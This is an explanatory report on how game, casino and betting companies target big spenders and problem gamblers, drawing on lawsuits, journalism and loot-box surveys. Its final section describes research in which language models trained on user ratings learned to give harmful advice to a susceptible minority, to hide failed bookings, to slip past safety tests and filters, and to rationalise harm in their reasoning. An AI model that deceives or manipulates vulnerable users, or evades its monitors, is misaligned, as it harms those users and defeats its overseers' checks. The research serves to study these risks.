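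A company could find out whether its VIP managers change how much players spend. Doyle co-founded SurgeROI, a firm that worked on tools to track the difference in revenue between lucrative players inside and outside VIP programmes. This comparison would be misleading if the company invited its keenest customers, who might have spent more anyway. If it invited eligible players at random and kept its notes on players' life events, it could also learn which kinds of player respond most to personal attention.

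### Harrah's loss alerts

Casinos used personal attention in this way long before mobile games did. According to the New York Times article, the casino company Harrah's started an influential loyalty programme in 1997. Its software detected when someone was losing more often than a slot machine's odds would predict and alerted an employee to approach the customer with a reward. The aim was to prevent a bad memory that might keep the customer away. The account comes from David Norton, a former Harrah's executive.

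For example, if a machine keeps an average of 10% of the money bet on it, someone who bets $500 should lose about $50. A customer who has lost $200 on those bets has had unusually bad luck. The alert identifies a moment when that customer may be about to give up, not a lasting weakness, since the same person may have good luck the next day.

Harrah's and Papaya therefore both acted on recent losses, and for a similar reason. The main difference is that casino customers could see they were getting a gift, while Papaya's players believed they had earned their wins. An arranged win might have convinced those players that their skill was improving and that another entry fee was a good bet.

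Features like the alert helped Harrah's raise its revenue from VIPs by more than 50%, according to the article. The figure doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and the programme had many parts, so nobody can tell from it how much the alerts contributed.

### Facebook's role in social casinos

Companies can also look for promising customers outside their own games. *How social casinos use Facebook to target the vulnerable* (Halverson, 2019), a report by the investigative outlet Reveal for PBS NewsHour, examined whether social casinos were using Facebook's data to reach people at risk of addiction. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in February 2026, describes the tools in more detail.

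Much of that detail comes from "success stories" that Facebook's owner, Meta, published to promote its advertising business. DoubleU Games used Facebook's "lookalike" tool to find new people who resembled groups of its existing players. Murka, the maker of Scatter Slots, used the same tool and demographic data to work out which players were claiming their hourly bonuses, then directed its outreach to those who weren't.

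In these examples, companies looked for people similar to their current players, and for players who might need a reminder. The examples aren't evidence that anyone asked Facebook to find addicts. But the results of a lookalike search depend on the group it starts from. If a casino supplied a list of its heaviest spenders, and many of them had gambling problems, the software might find more people with similar problems without anyone at either company labelling them as vulnerable. The success stories make this a realistic concern, but they contain no statement that DoubleU or Murka used such a list.

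Meta also promoted the benefits of having players log in to games through Facebook. In Scatter Slots, the 35% of monthly players who did so generated 71% of the revenue, about four and a half times as much per player as the rest. Logging in may not have caused the higher spending, because keen players have more reason to connect their accounts to save their progress and compete with friends.

Facebook has a direct interest in this spending because it takes 30% of what players pay through its platform. A class action in California accuses it of taking part in illegal gambling. One of the 26 plaintiffs, Ben Kramer, says he played DoubleDown Casino for nearly 50 hours a week and lost more than $220,000. In September 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against Facebook, Apple and Google. The companies had relied on the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post,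 but the judge ruled it didn't cover processing payments. The decision did not settle whether Kramer's account is true. Meta did not respond to the Tech Transparency Project's questions.

The same report quotes a 2011 interview with Glenn Walcott, then president of the company behind DoubleDown Casino. He said that a social casino could do things that would send a Las Vegas operator to jail, "because we change the odds just for fun". Because Walcott was speaking on the record about his own company, this is good evidence that it altered odds at the time, but he didn't say that it altered them for particular players. By contrast, the plaintiffs' own lawyers wrote that the odds in High 5's apps never changed.

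### Lawsuits over AI in sports betting

The most direct accusation that a company used AI to find susceptible people comes from a proposed class action filed in Massachusetts in 2026. It alleges that DraftKings, a sports betting company, uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose, then sends them promotions to get them to bet more (Law360, *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*).

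Two other lawsuits make related accusations against DraftKings and its competitor FanDuel. John Farley and Michael Fox filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in New York on behalf of other bettors. They allege that the companies used targeted promotions and behavioural tracking to keep people gambling, according to ClaimDepot's *Class action claims FanDuel and DraftKings designed platforms to drive compulsive betting*. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit described by Front Office Sports, two men allege that the companies use AI to turn each customer's betting history and app usage into personalised gambling opportunities. One of them, Terry Thompson, says he lost about $1.86 million across the two apps.

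These are allegations in complaints, which plaintiffs write before they see a company's internal records. Large losses may show that a customer was harmed, but not why he received a promotion. A bettor can also "tend to lose" without being vulnerable. Some people pick teams badly, and a bookmaker earns more from them than from winners.

Suppose two customers each lose $200 a month. The first sticks to a fixed entertainment budget, and a $20 free bet doesn't change what he spends. The second chases his losses, and the same free bet leads him to lose another $150. A model that predicts monthly losses would rank them equally, but an uplift model, which estimates how much the free bet changes each customer's losses, would rank the second man higher. It could do this without any input called "addiction", because it would be trained only to find the customers from whom a free bet earns the company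 the most.

The lawsuits could reveal whether DraftKings built anything like this. The most useful documents would show what its models were built to predict, whether it withheld promotions from a randomly chosen group of customers, and what it did when a customer showed signs of a gambling problem, since the same prediction could trigger either a free bet or a spending limit. In Britain, litigation over Sky Betting's profiling of a gambler has mostly concerned whether he consented to the use of his data.

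### Spending, losing streaks and vulnerability

Companies have acted on several different signals, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Company | Signal that it used or allegedly used | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Papaya | Losing streaks | Trial evidence; neither side disputed that it fixed results |
| Harrah's | Losses beyond the odds | Journalism, from a former executive's account |
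| High 5 | A low coin balance, frequent play and large bets | Facts in the court's order |
| High 5 | High spending by people who said they were addicted | Plaintiffs' account of internal messages and trial evidence |
| Zynga | Preferences, complaints and life events of selected players | Journalism, largely from a former manager |
| Papergames | Total spending | Journalism |
| DoubleU and Murka | Similarity to current players, or unclaimed bonuses | Meta's published success stories |
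| DraftKings | Vulnerability and a tendency to lose | Allegation |

Companies most commonly base special treatment on spending, and Papergames states how much a player must spend to enter each tier. There is also good evidence that companies respond to a player's momentary state. Papaya's arranged wins are the clearest example. They count as an attempt to target susceptibility, because the company expected a win to matter more to someone who had been losing. But Papaya acted on a general belief about losing streaks, and the trial evidence described here does not show that it measured how strongly each person responded.

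There is less evidence that a company knowingly pursued addicts. It comes mainly from the High 5 plaintiffs' account, which is specific enough to take seriously, and from the newer complaints against betting companies. None of these cases shows a company inferring a trait such as impulsiveness from play and then using it to choose a sales tactic.

A company can concentrate its attention on vulnerable people without trying to identify them, simply by selecting the players who spend the most. Surveys link heavy spending on some games with problem gambling. Suppose a social casino has 100,000 players, 2,000 of whom have a gambling problem, and 300 of those 2,000 are among its 1,000 biggest spenders. If the company gives each of the 1,000 biggest spenders a personal manager, 15% of the players with a gambling problem will get one, compared with about 0.7% of the others, which makes problem gamblers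 21 times as likely to get the extra attention.

A company that wants to avoid this outcome has to look for signs of harm and treat players who show them differently. If two customers each spend $1,000 a month and one writes to say she can't stop, a system based only on spending will keep sending both the same free coins.

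## Surveys of who spends heavily and who is harmed

A company can pick out its biggest spenders from its sales records, but those records don't show which of them have a gambling problem or can't afford what they spend. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by asking players about their spending, gambling, income and health. Most of this work concerns loot boxes.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

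Problem gambling is gambling that damages a person's finances, relationships or work. Most of the surveys measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions, such as whether someone has borrowed money or sold anything to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and the studies by Zendle described here count anyone with a total of 8 or more as a problem gambler.

In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2018) asked 7,422 adult gamers these questions and how much they spent each month. The average answer for loot boxes fell between the $1–5 and $5–10 brackets among people with no gambling problem, and between the $20–30 and $30–40 brackets among problem gamblers.

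Zendle and Cairns report the strength of this link as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in spending that goes with differences between groups. For loot boxes, η² was 0.054, so four levels of gambling severity accounted for 5.4% of the variation in players' spending ranks. For other in-game purchases, it was only 0.004, or 0.4%. The two figures should have been closer if problem gamblers simply overspent on everything.

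An η² of 0.054 is roughly a correlation of 0.23, which is too weak for anyone to tell from it whether a particular big spender has a gambling problem. Zendle and Cairns recruited people on Reddit with a message that mentioned loot boxes and gambling, which may have attracted players with strong feelings about both. Only 104 respondents were problem gamblers.

Zendle and Cairns (2019) tried to fix the recruitment problem in a replication, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*. They invited American players to a survey about spending in games, hid the gambling questions among others about impulsiveness, and removed 119 people who guessed the purpose. Among the remaining 1,172, the link between problem gambling and spending on loot boxes had an η² of 0.051, almost the same as before, but the η² for spending on other items rose to 0.025. The link therefore looks less specific to loot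 boxes than it did in the first survey. About 18% of this sample scored as problem gamblers, compared with 1.4% in the first, so the sample is a poor guide to how common gambling problems are among players.

*Beyond loot boxes* (Zendle, 2020) surveyed 1,081 British adults chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Of these, 2.2% were problem gamblers. The correlation with problem gambling was 0.14 for buying loot boxes and 0.21 for both social casino spending and betting on video game competitions. It was 0.20 even for watching other people gamble live online. The correlation for loot boxes may be low partly because few people in the sample bought them.

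*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) cites a meta-analysis, or pooled analysis of many studies, that found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling. A commentary on *Prediction of problem gambling by demographics, gaming behavior and psychological correlates* reports that the link also appears in mainland China.

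Results for adolescents are less consistent. Close and Lloyd mention two surveys in *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes* that found stronger links than in adults. But *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* reports a correlation of only 0.06 between problem gambling risk and spending on gacha games, in which players pay for random characters or items. The correlation was not statistically significant. *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents* reports that in-game purchases in general were associated with gambling symptoms, but that opening loot boxes was not after statistical adjustment. That study asked only whether teenagers had opened loot boxes, so it couldn't distinguish occasional from heavy use.

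### Three explanations for the link

Loot boxes could cause gambling problems, people with gambling problems could be drawn to loot boxes, or a third factor, such as impulsiveness, could lead to both. More than one of these could be true.

Researchers test the first explanation by following people over time. Palmer and colleagues surveyed young adults in British Columbia, Canada, and tried to survey them again six months later. Of the 83 who did not gamble at the start, 54 answered the second survey. Those who had spent more on loot boxes later spent more on gambling. Loot box spending also predicted who would start gambling, but only in an analysis that incorporated the results of an earlier, larger study by two of the same researchers. In that study, loot box spending predicted who would start, but spending on items with known contents did not.

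*Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* reviews other research of this kind. All five studies of adolescents found that earlier exposure predicted later gambling problems, as did two of the four relevant studies of adults. Two studies tested the opposite path, from gambling to gaming, and found no significant effect. Some of the reviewed studies looked at gambling advertisements or other forms of exposure instead of loot boxes.

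Even if people bought loot boxes before they started gambling, that wouldn't prove that loot boxes were the cause. An impulsive teenager might buy loot boxes first because they are easy to get, and might have started betting once old enough to enter a casino even without them. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, a survey of 1,495 loot box buyers, gives this explanation some support. Buyers with riskier loot box habits tended to be more impulsive and to hold more of the beliefs about gambling that researchers associate with problem gambling.

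Some evidence also supports the second explanation. Zendle asked 72 people who had both gambled and bought loot boxes which they did first, and 42 said gambling and 17 said loot boxes. But 71% of his whole sample had gambled in the past year, often just by buying a lottery ticket, so many people would have gambled first whatever the cause.

The removal of loot boxes from the game Heroes of the Storm provided a better test. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* reports that problem gamblers spent significantly less in the game afterwards, which suggests that the boxes had attracted some of their money. The result did not hold up under every statistical test, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. It is still useful because it shows how players responded to a change in the game. Spending fell more among players with more severe gambling problems.

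If the second explanation is right, a company can reach vulnerable people by accident, because someone who already has a gambling problem can qualify for a VIP programme just by spending a lot. The same would happen if impulsiveness explained both the gambling and the spending. Which explanation is right matters more for deciding whether banning loot boxes would prevent gambling problems.

### Whether heavy spenders can afford it

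*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) tested the industry's claim, as described by Close and Lloyd, that big spenders are simply high earners who can afford an expensive hobby. It pooled the answers of 7,767 loot box buyers from earlier surveys. The 5% who spent more than $100 a month supplied about half the revenue. Spending had a correlation of 0.34 with problem gambling but only 0.02 with earnings, which was not statistically significant.

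Close and Lloyd add that almost a third of the top 5% were problem gamblers. They conclude that developers seem to make outsized profits from at-risk players but not from wealthy ones. The claim about wealthy players goes too far, because a correlation near zero means that big spenders were about as well off as other buyers, so some of them were wealthy. The correlation does contradict the claim that big spenders are generally richer. The UK trade body UKIE said in response to the report that the industry had already taken action on loot boxes, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot boxes reported structurally and psychologically akin to gambling*.

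Some evidence fits the industry's reply better. PsyPost's *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* describes a study in which loot box buyers were more likely than other gamers to have full-time jobs and upper-middle-class incomes. They also had higher rates of depression, anxiety and addictive behaviour, so people with good incomes can still be vulnerable. Because the study compared buyers with non-buyers, it can't show whether the heaviest spenders were richer than other buyers.

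The amount spent can also be misleading on its own. Spending $100 a month takes up 5% of a $2,000 monthly disposable income but half of a $200 one. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* (Drummond, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that, within the same income bracket, people at high risk of gambling harm spend more on loot boxes than people at low risk, so differences in income can't explain all of their higher spending.

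Drummond and colleagues also reanalysed two surveys that had found no link between higher loot box spending and greater psychological distress. In the first, a link appeared once they divided each person's spending by their disposable income. They estimated that someone who spent all of their disposable income on loot boxes was twice as likely to be in extreme distress as someone who spent none. But only about 0.3% of participants spent that much, and 1.4% spent at least half. The link weakened and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for gambling problems. The second survey, of players in China, showed no link even after the adjustment for income.

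*Loot box purchasing and indebtedness* (Sirola, Nyrhinen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar role for gambling problems in a study of debt. It surveyed 2,022 people in Finland, Sweden and the UK who had gambled in the past year, and asked how their loot box buying had changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lonelier people reported larger increases. Increased buying was associated with problem gambling, which was associated with debt. Among people with similar problem gambling scores, however, those who had increased their buying were slightly less in debt.

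That doesn't mean loot boxes protect anyone from debt. Sirola and colleagues asked about changes in buying rather than amounts spent, and they surveyed each person only once. People with money troubles may already have cut back on games. The results do suggest that a company worried about harm should look for signs of problem gambling as well as large purchases.

The best evidence on whether teenagers can afford their in-game spending comes from Austria. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,308 pupils aged 10 to 19 in randomly selected school classes about all in-game purchases, not just loot boxes. About a third had spent money in the past year. The top 10% of these spenders accounted for 61.4% of the total and spent an average of €1,005 each. Among all paying pupils who answered a question about their finances, half had €50 a month or less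 to spend on everything.

Heavy spenders' families were no better off than other paying pupils' families, judging by questions about cars, holidays and housing. But 14.1% of heavy spenders met the survey's criteria for gaming disorder, a loss of control over playing, compared with 4.2% of the others. Meschik and colleagues also found more signs of gambling disorder among heavy spenders, but only 103 pupils had gambled and answered the questions about it.

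The Austrian figures also support part of the industry's case, since about 86% of the heavy spenders did not meet the criteria for gaming disorder. In an interview for *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs* (Dolan, 2026), Meschik said that most players seem to use paid features without problems. He argued for extra safeguards for the smaller group who spend the most.

Almost all these results rely on players' own reports of their spending. Players may forget small purchases, and heavy spenders may play down large ones. *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players* calls such reports notoriously inaccurate, and notes that game companies are often reluctant to share their data. A better study would ask players to share their purchase histories and answer questions about gambling and money.

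### What players say about how games sell to them

The claim that big spenders are willing hobbyists also assumes consent, but a player who can afford a purchase may still feel tricked or pressured into it. Drummond and colleagues cite research showing that people who spend more on loot boxes regret their purchases more. This suggests that spending is a poor measure of enjoyment.

Petrovskaya and Zendle, in *Predatory monetisation?*, asked 1,104 players to describe a time when a game's sales methods seemed misleading, aggressive or unfair. From the answers, they identified 35 techniques and sorted them into eight groups:

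- ways of designing play to drive spending
- products that don't meet expectations
- charges for basic conveniences
- predatory advertising
- in-game currencies
- advantages that players can buy over others, known as "pay to win"
- the presence of in-game purchases at all
- other practices

Petrovskaya and Zendle think several of the practices may conflict with British consumer protection rules. Their survey is good evidence of what players object to, but not of how common each practice is, because they asked specifically for bad experiences. Some complaints are also matters of taste, such as a dislike of all in-game purchases, while others come from players who paid for something that didn't match its description.

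In Close and Lloyd's interviews, regular loot box buyers described pressure from limited-time events, discounts for larger purchases and a fear of missing out on items their friends had. One, whose card details were already stored in the game, said "I could spend £500 in five seconds". Another took his first job while still at school and recalled spending at least half the pay on the football game FIFA. Others enjoyed opening boxes with friends or wanted to support a free game they liked. Someone can buy willingly on most days and still make purchases under pressure that they later regret.

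### How many of the targeted players would be vulnerable

Suppose a game has 100,000 paying players and the company gives special offers to the top 1% by spending, or 1,000 people. Assume that 2.2% of all the players are problem gamblers, the rate Zendle found among British adults. That makes 2,200 people. The share of problem gamblers in the targeted group is then:

share = base rate × over-representation

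The base rate here, the share of problem gamblers among all paying players, is 2.2%. Over-representation is the share of problem gamblers in the targeted group divided by the base rate.

| Over-representation | Problem gamblers among the 1,000 targeted | Chance that a problem gambler is targeted | Chance that another player is targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 22 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 times | 110 | 5% | 0.9% |
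| 10 times | 220 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 15 times | 330 | 15% | 0.7% |

The surveys only roughly indicate which row is realistic. If spending and gambling problems followed a bell curve with the correlation of 0.34 that Close and colleagues found, problem gamblers would make up about 12% of the top 1%, or 5.5 times their share of all players. Close and Lloyd's figure of almost a third would imply about 15 times, but the surveys they pooled may have attracted unusually many problem gamblers. Among the Austrian pupils, gaming disorder was only 2.7 times as common in the top 10% of spenders as among all paying pupils.

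For a game that sells loot boxes, a factor between three and ten seems reasonable and would make 7 to 22% of the targeted players problem gamblers. The factor of 15 in the earlier social casino example is at the high end. The result depends just as much on the base rate. If 5% of a social casino's paying players had a gambling problem, a factor of ten would make them half of the targeted group.

The industry can therefore be right that most big spenders don't have a gambling problem, even though its targeting falls disproportionately on people who do. With a factor of ten, a problem gambler is about 12 times as likely as another player to receive the special offers. The count also leaves out other people who might be vulnerable, such as those with gaming disorder, money troubles or milder gambling problems.

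How much harm the offers could do depends on the game. Purchase records from 2,873 mobile games over 624 days show that the top 1% of payers spent an average of $16,679 each in one casino game and $49 each in another game. A company could target all the biggest spenders in the $49 game without putting many of them in financial danger. In the casino game, even if only 7% of the biggest spenders were problem gamblers, the company would be encouraging some people with a gambling problem to spend more after they had already spent thousands of dollars.

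## Simulated training runs in which language models target susceptible users

A game company that gives special attention to its biggest spenders can end up focusing on problem gamblers without looking for them. Something similar could happen to a chatbot during training if some users reward bad advice. Researchers tested this in 2024 with simulated users, and their models learned to give harmful replies to a small susceptible minority while treating nearly everyone else well.

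### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

A language model can give many replies to the same message, each with some probability. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually adjust those probabilities using people's judgements of its replies. They mostly pay annotators for these judgements, but users' ratings are free. If users give one reply a thumbs up and another a thumbs down, training makes replies like the first more likely and replies like the second less likely.

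A thumbs up only shows that the user approved. People may also approve of a reply that flatters them or falsely reports that a task is finished.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same message. Each round of training had four steps:

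1. The model replies to simulated users, each with a new opening message.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The software labels the top sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down".
4. KTO updates the model on those examples, and the next round begins with the updated model.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations in four settings.

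| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and wants to carry on | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Report a successful booking, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
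| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first runs, every user's ratings rewarded such replies, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also increased in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

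Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing two kinds of user. They call users "gameable" if harmful means can win their approval. Each conversation began with notes like those in a chat assistant's memory, about the user's age, job, history and character. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model that simulated the ratings also had different instructions for the two groups.

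Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to the others. In a run with 10% gameable users, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether to take a little to get through the week. The trained model told him to take it when notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but warned him against it when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

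The word "gullible" is an easy clue, so the researchers tried others in a population that was half gameable. In one run, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. In another run, conversations with both groups began identically, so the model had to tell the users apart as it talked to them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

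The colour result shows that a model can target people without a theory of what makes them vulnerable. Because its replies vary at random, similar users receive different replies, and their ratings show which kind works on which users. The process resembles a game company's use of randomised offers, and is closer to measuring how users respond than to inferring a trait.

But the ratings measure whether users approved of a reply, not whether it persuaded them. The therapy users already wanted to continue, so a harmful reply didn't have to change their minds. The advice setting simulated changes in users' choices, but all its users were gameable. The 2% result therefore concerns finding people who reward bad advice, some of whom may be no easier to persuade than anyone else.

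### Why selective treatment earns more

A small calculation shows why training favours treating the two groups differently. Suppose users give these average ratings, which are invented.

| User | Honest reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable | 4 | 9 |
| Not gameable | 7 | 2 |

If 2% of users are gameable, the average rating depends on the policy as follows:

- honest replies to everyone: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.94
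- harmful replies to everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- harmful replies to gameable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04

Selective treatment scores p × (9 − 4) more points than honesty, where p is the share of gameable users. The gain is only 0.1 points here, but it is positive however small the group. Harmful replies to everyone would outscore honest ones only if more than half of users were gameable. In the puzzle game that Pape and colleagues studied, personal prices added little because the best price was nearly the same for every player, whereas here the highest-scoring reply for one group is the lowest-scoring for the other.

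The calculation assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. Suppose it relies on a sign that 90% of gameable users show. Among 10,000 users, 180 of the 200 gameable ones show it. If 1% of the others do too, the model gives 98 people a harmful reply by mistake. Targeting then gains 180 × 5 = 900 rating points and loses 98 × 5 = 490, for a net gain of 410. If 5% of the others show the sign, the model makes 490 mistakes and loses 2,450 points, so it would score higher by being honest with everyone.

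The 2% result therefore depends on how clearly the notes separated the two groups. The tests with more ambiguous clues used a population that was half gameable, where a sign that someone is gameable is much more likely to be right than in a population with only 2%. In an online post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. If 2% of a service's ten million users were gameable, it would have 200,000 such users, which is plenty to learn from. But more examples can't make an unreliable sign reliable, and a real chatbot would need to find more reliable signs.

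### Safety tests and attempted fixes

Standard tests barely detected the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. When 2% of therapy users had been gameable in training, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test questions don't describe a gullible user, so they don't trigger the model's harmful behaviour. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, although nobody deliberately planted it in this case.

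A reader of the post suggested running the tests with each user's stored memory included. The researchers replied that this could take few enough resources to do regularly and would probably catch some, but not all, of the harm.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm during training, first by mixing in standard safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the fix had worked.

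Next, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched to a different kind of deception. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, it raised doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

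In the therapy setting, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies and eventually removed almost every conversation, but the model still became extremely harmful. The researchers think this happened because slightly bad replies, mild enough to pass the filter, earned better ratings than good ones, and the model extended the pattern to worse replies. If they are right, developers would need to delete the worst examples and also check whether users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies.

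When the researchers asked the trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, and the model wrote in its reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". A monitor that looked only for openly stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases.

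### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

All the users in the study were simulated, and in three of the four settings Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the chatbot and the person rating it. The chatbot may therefore have learned to exploit quirks of the simulated user instead of weaknesses that real people have. *LOGIGEN* (2026) demonstrates this risk in training for ordinary software tasks. An agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards in training but did worse on a separate test than one trained with a more varied simulated user.

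Later research is mixed on how well simulated users match real ones. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a simulator matched human annotators' choices 67.7% of the time, close to the annotators' 72.2% agreement with each other. But they were choosing from fixed options in a software-planning task, and Claude and GPT-5 couldn't convincingly play a non-expert who doesn't know or doesn't care. In an example from *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a real user changes direction mid-chat while every simulated user continues from the previous reply. A person losing patience with a flattering chatbot might also change direction, or leave.

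Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users don't have to resemble most people. If a small minority rewards harmful replies, a model could still learn to identify them during training. They expect such a minority because people like to have their views confirmed, rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. The booking setting is the most convincing of the four because even a careful user can't see a hidden error. But everyone is equally exposed to such errors, so it is also the least relevant to targeting.

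They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on real people's judgements led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. This supports the idea that training can reward deception, but it doesn't show targeting, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply.

The researchers also note that, among real products, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their theory, but companion chatbots may attract more vulnerable people, so the training may not be the cause.

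The models were small by 2026 standards. Larger ones may be better at recognising a susceptible user, but they may also have had better safety training, so it's hard to say whether they would target such users more or less. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective. Their attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to show this.

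Later related work has studied other problems. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines misalignment in models that compete for audiences, where the aim is to win over a group rather than pick out individuals. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to everyone. It mentions OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy in GPT-4o as a sign of the risks of learning from user feedback. The *LLM Hypnosis* result and the GPT-4o case both suggest that feedback can change a model in ways its developer didn't intend, but neither model singled out susceptible users.

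Williams and colleagues considered an experiment with real users too costly and ethically difficult. But a company with real user ratings could test the main assumption without training a model. Independent reviewers could pick out harmful replies in its logs, and the company could then check whether an identifiable group of users gave those replies a thumbs up unusually often.

### Inferring personal details from text

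Outside a simulation, a model isn't told which users are gullible, so it would have to infer what people are like from what they write. Language models are good at some of this. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), they inferred details such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as using human investigators and took far less time. Standard anonymisation software didn't prevent these inferences.

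A chatbot can also ask questions, which a model that only reads old posts can't do. *Beyond Memorization* explores chatbots that steer a conversation towards personal information with apparently harmless questions. Game designers can similarly build in choices that reveal a player's preferences.

Personality is harder to judge than location or income. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research concluding that language models can infer it from free-form conversations. As in the studies that inferred traits from play, an inference that matched a questionnaire would not show how a person responds to pressure. *Language Models Model Us* argues that these inferences would still help a manipulative system, because a deceiver needs to know what a listener will believe. That is plausible, but this knowledge is one part of manipulation, and a good tutor needs it too.

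### Looking for a user model inside the network

Researchers can also look for information about the user in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. They train a probe, usually a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict something about the user.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open model, to identify a user's age, gender, education level and social class. Language models wrote the conversations, each for an invented user. The best probes identified the right category in 94 to 98% of conversations held back from training. With 19 real people, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Most participants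 were highly educated, so accuracy could differ among the wider public.

The probes' high scores on invented conversations may be weak evidence about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on short word patterns in the same conversations, without using the model's internal activity, and it was right 92 to 98% of the time. The writers had been told to make each user's attribute show, so the text alone revealed it. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

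Chen and colleagues found better evidence by changing the activations. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted the activations towards low social class, it claimed that there were no direct flights. Across 30 test questions for each attribute, such changes altered the replies in the expected direction at least 93% of the time. These activations clearly affect how the model treats people, but pushing the model towards an idea about a user doesn't prove that it would have formed that idea on its own.

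In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used newer models, about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and treated its answers as its "beliefs". They compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and fed these to a second copy that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave answers similar to the first's.

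The 13 attributes in the study include some that matter more for manipulation than age or gender, such as whether a user trusts AI, tolerates its errors or wants confirmation rather than truth. Editing the 128 numbers changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, but also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Editing the user's inferred intent also changed how often the model refused requests.

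These models don't seem to represent how trusting a user is separately from other traits. Holmov and colleagues found that "trusting", "well-intentioned", "tolerant of errors" and "conversational" all lay in almost the same direction in the activations. A model that barely distinguishes these traits might confuse a friendly expert with someone who believes whatever it writes. The study compared the probes with the models' answers, not with facts about the users, so it doesn't show whether the models were right about anyone.

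Invented users can mislead researchers. Probes trained on explicit statements about a user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on real conversations. A model trained to spot the word "gullible" in its notes might fail to recognise a gullible person from an ordinary chat.

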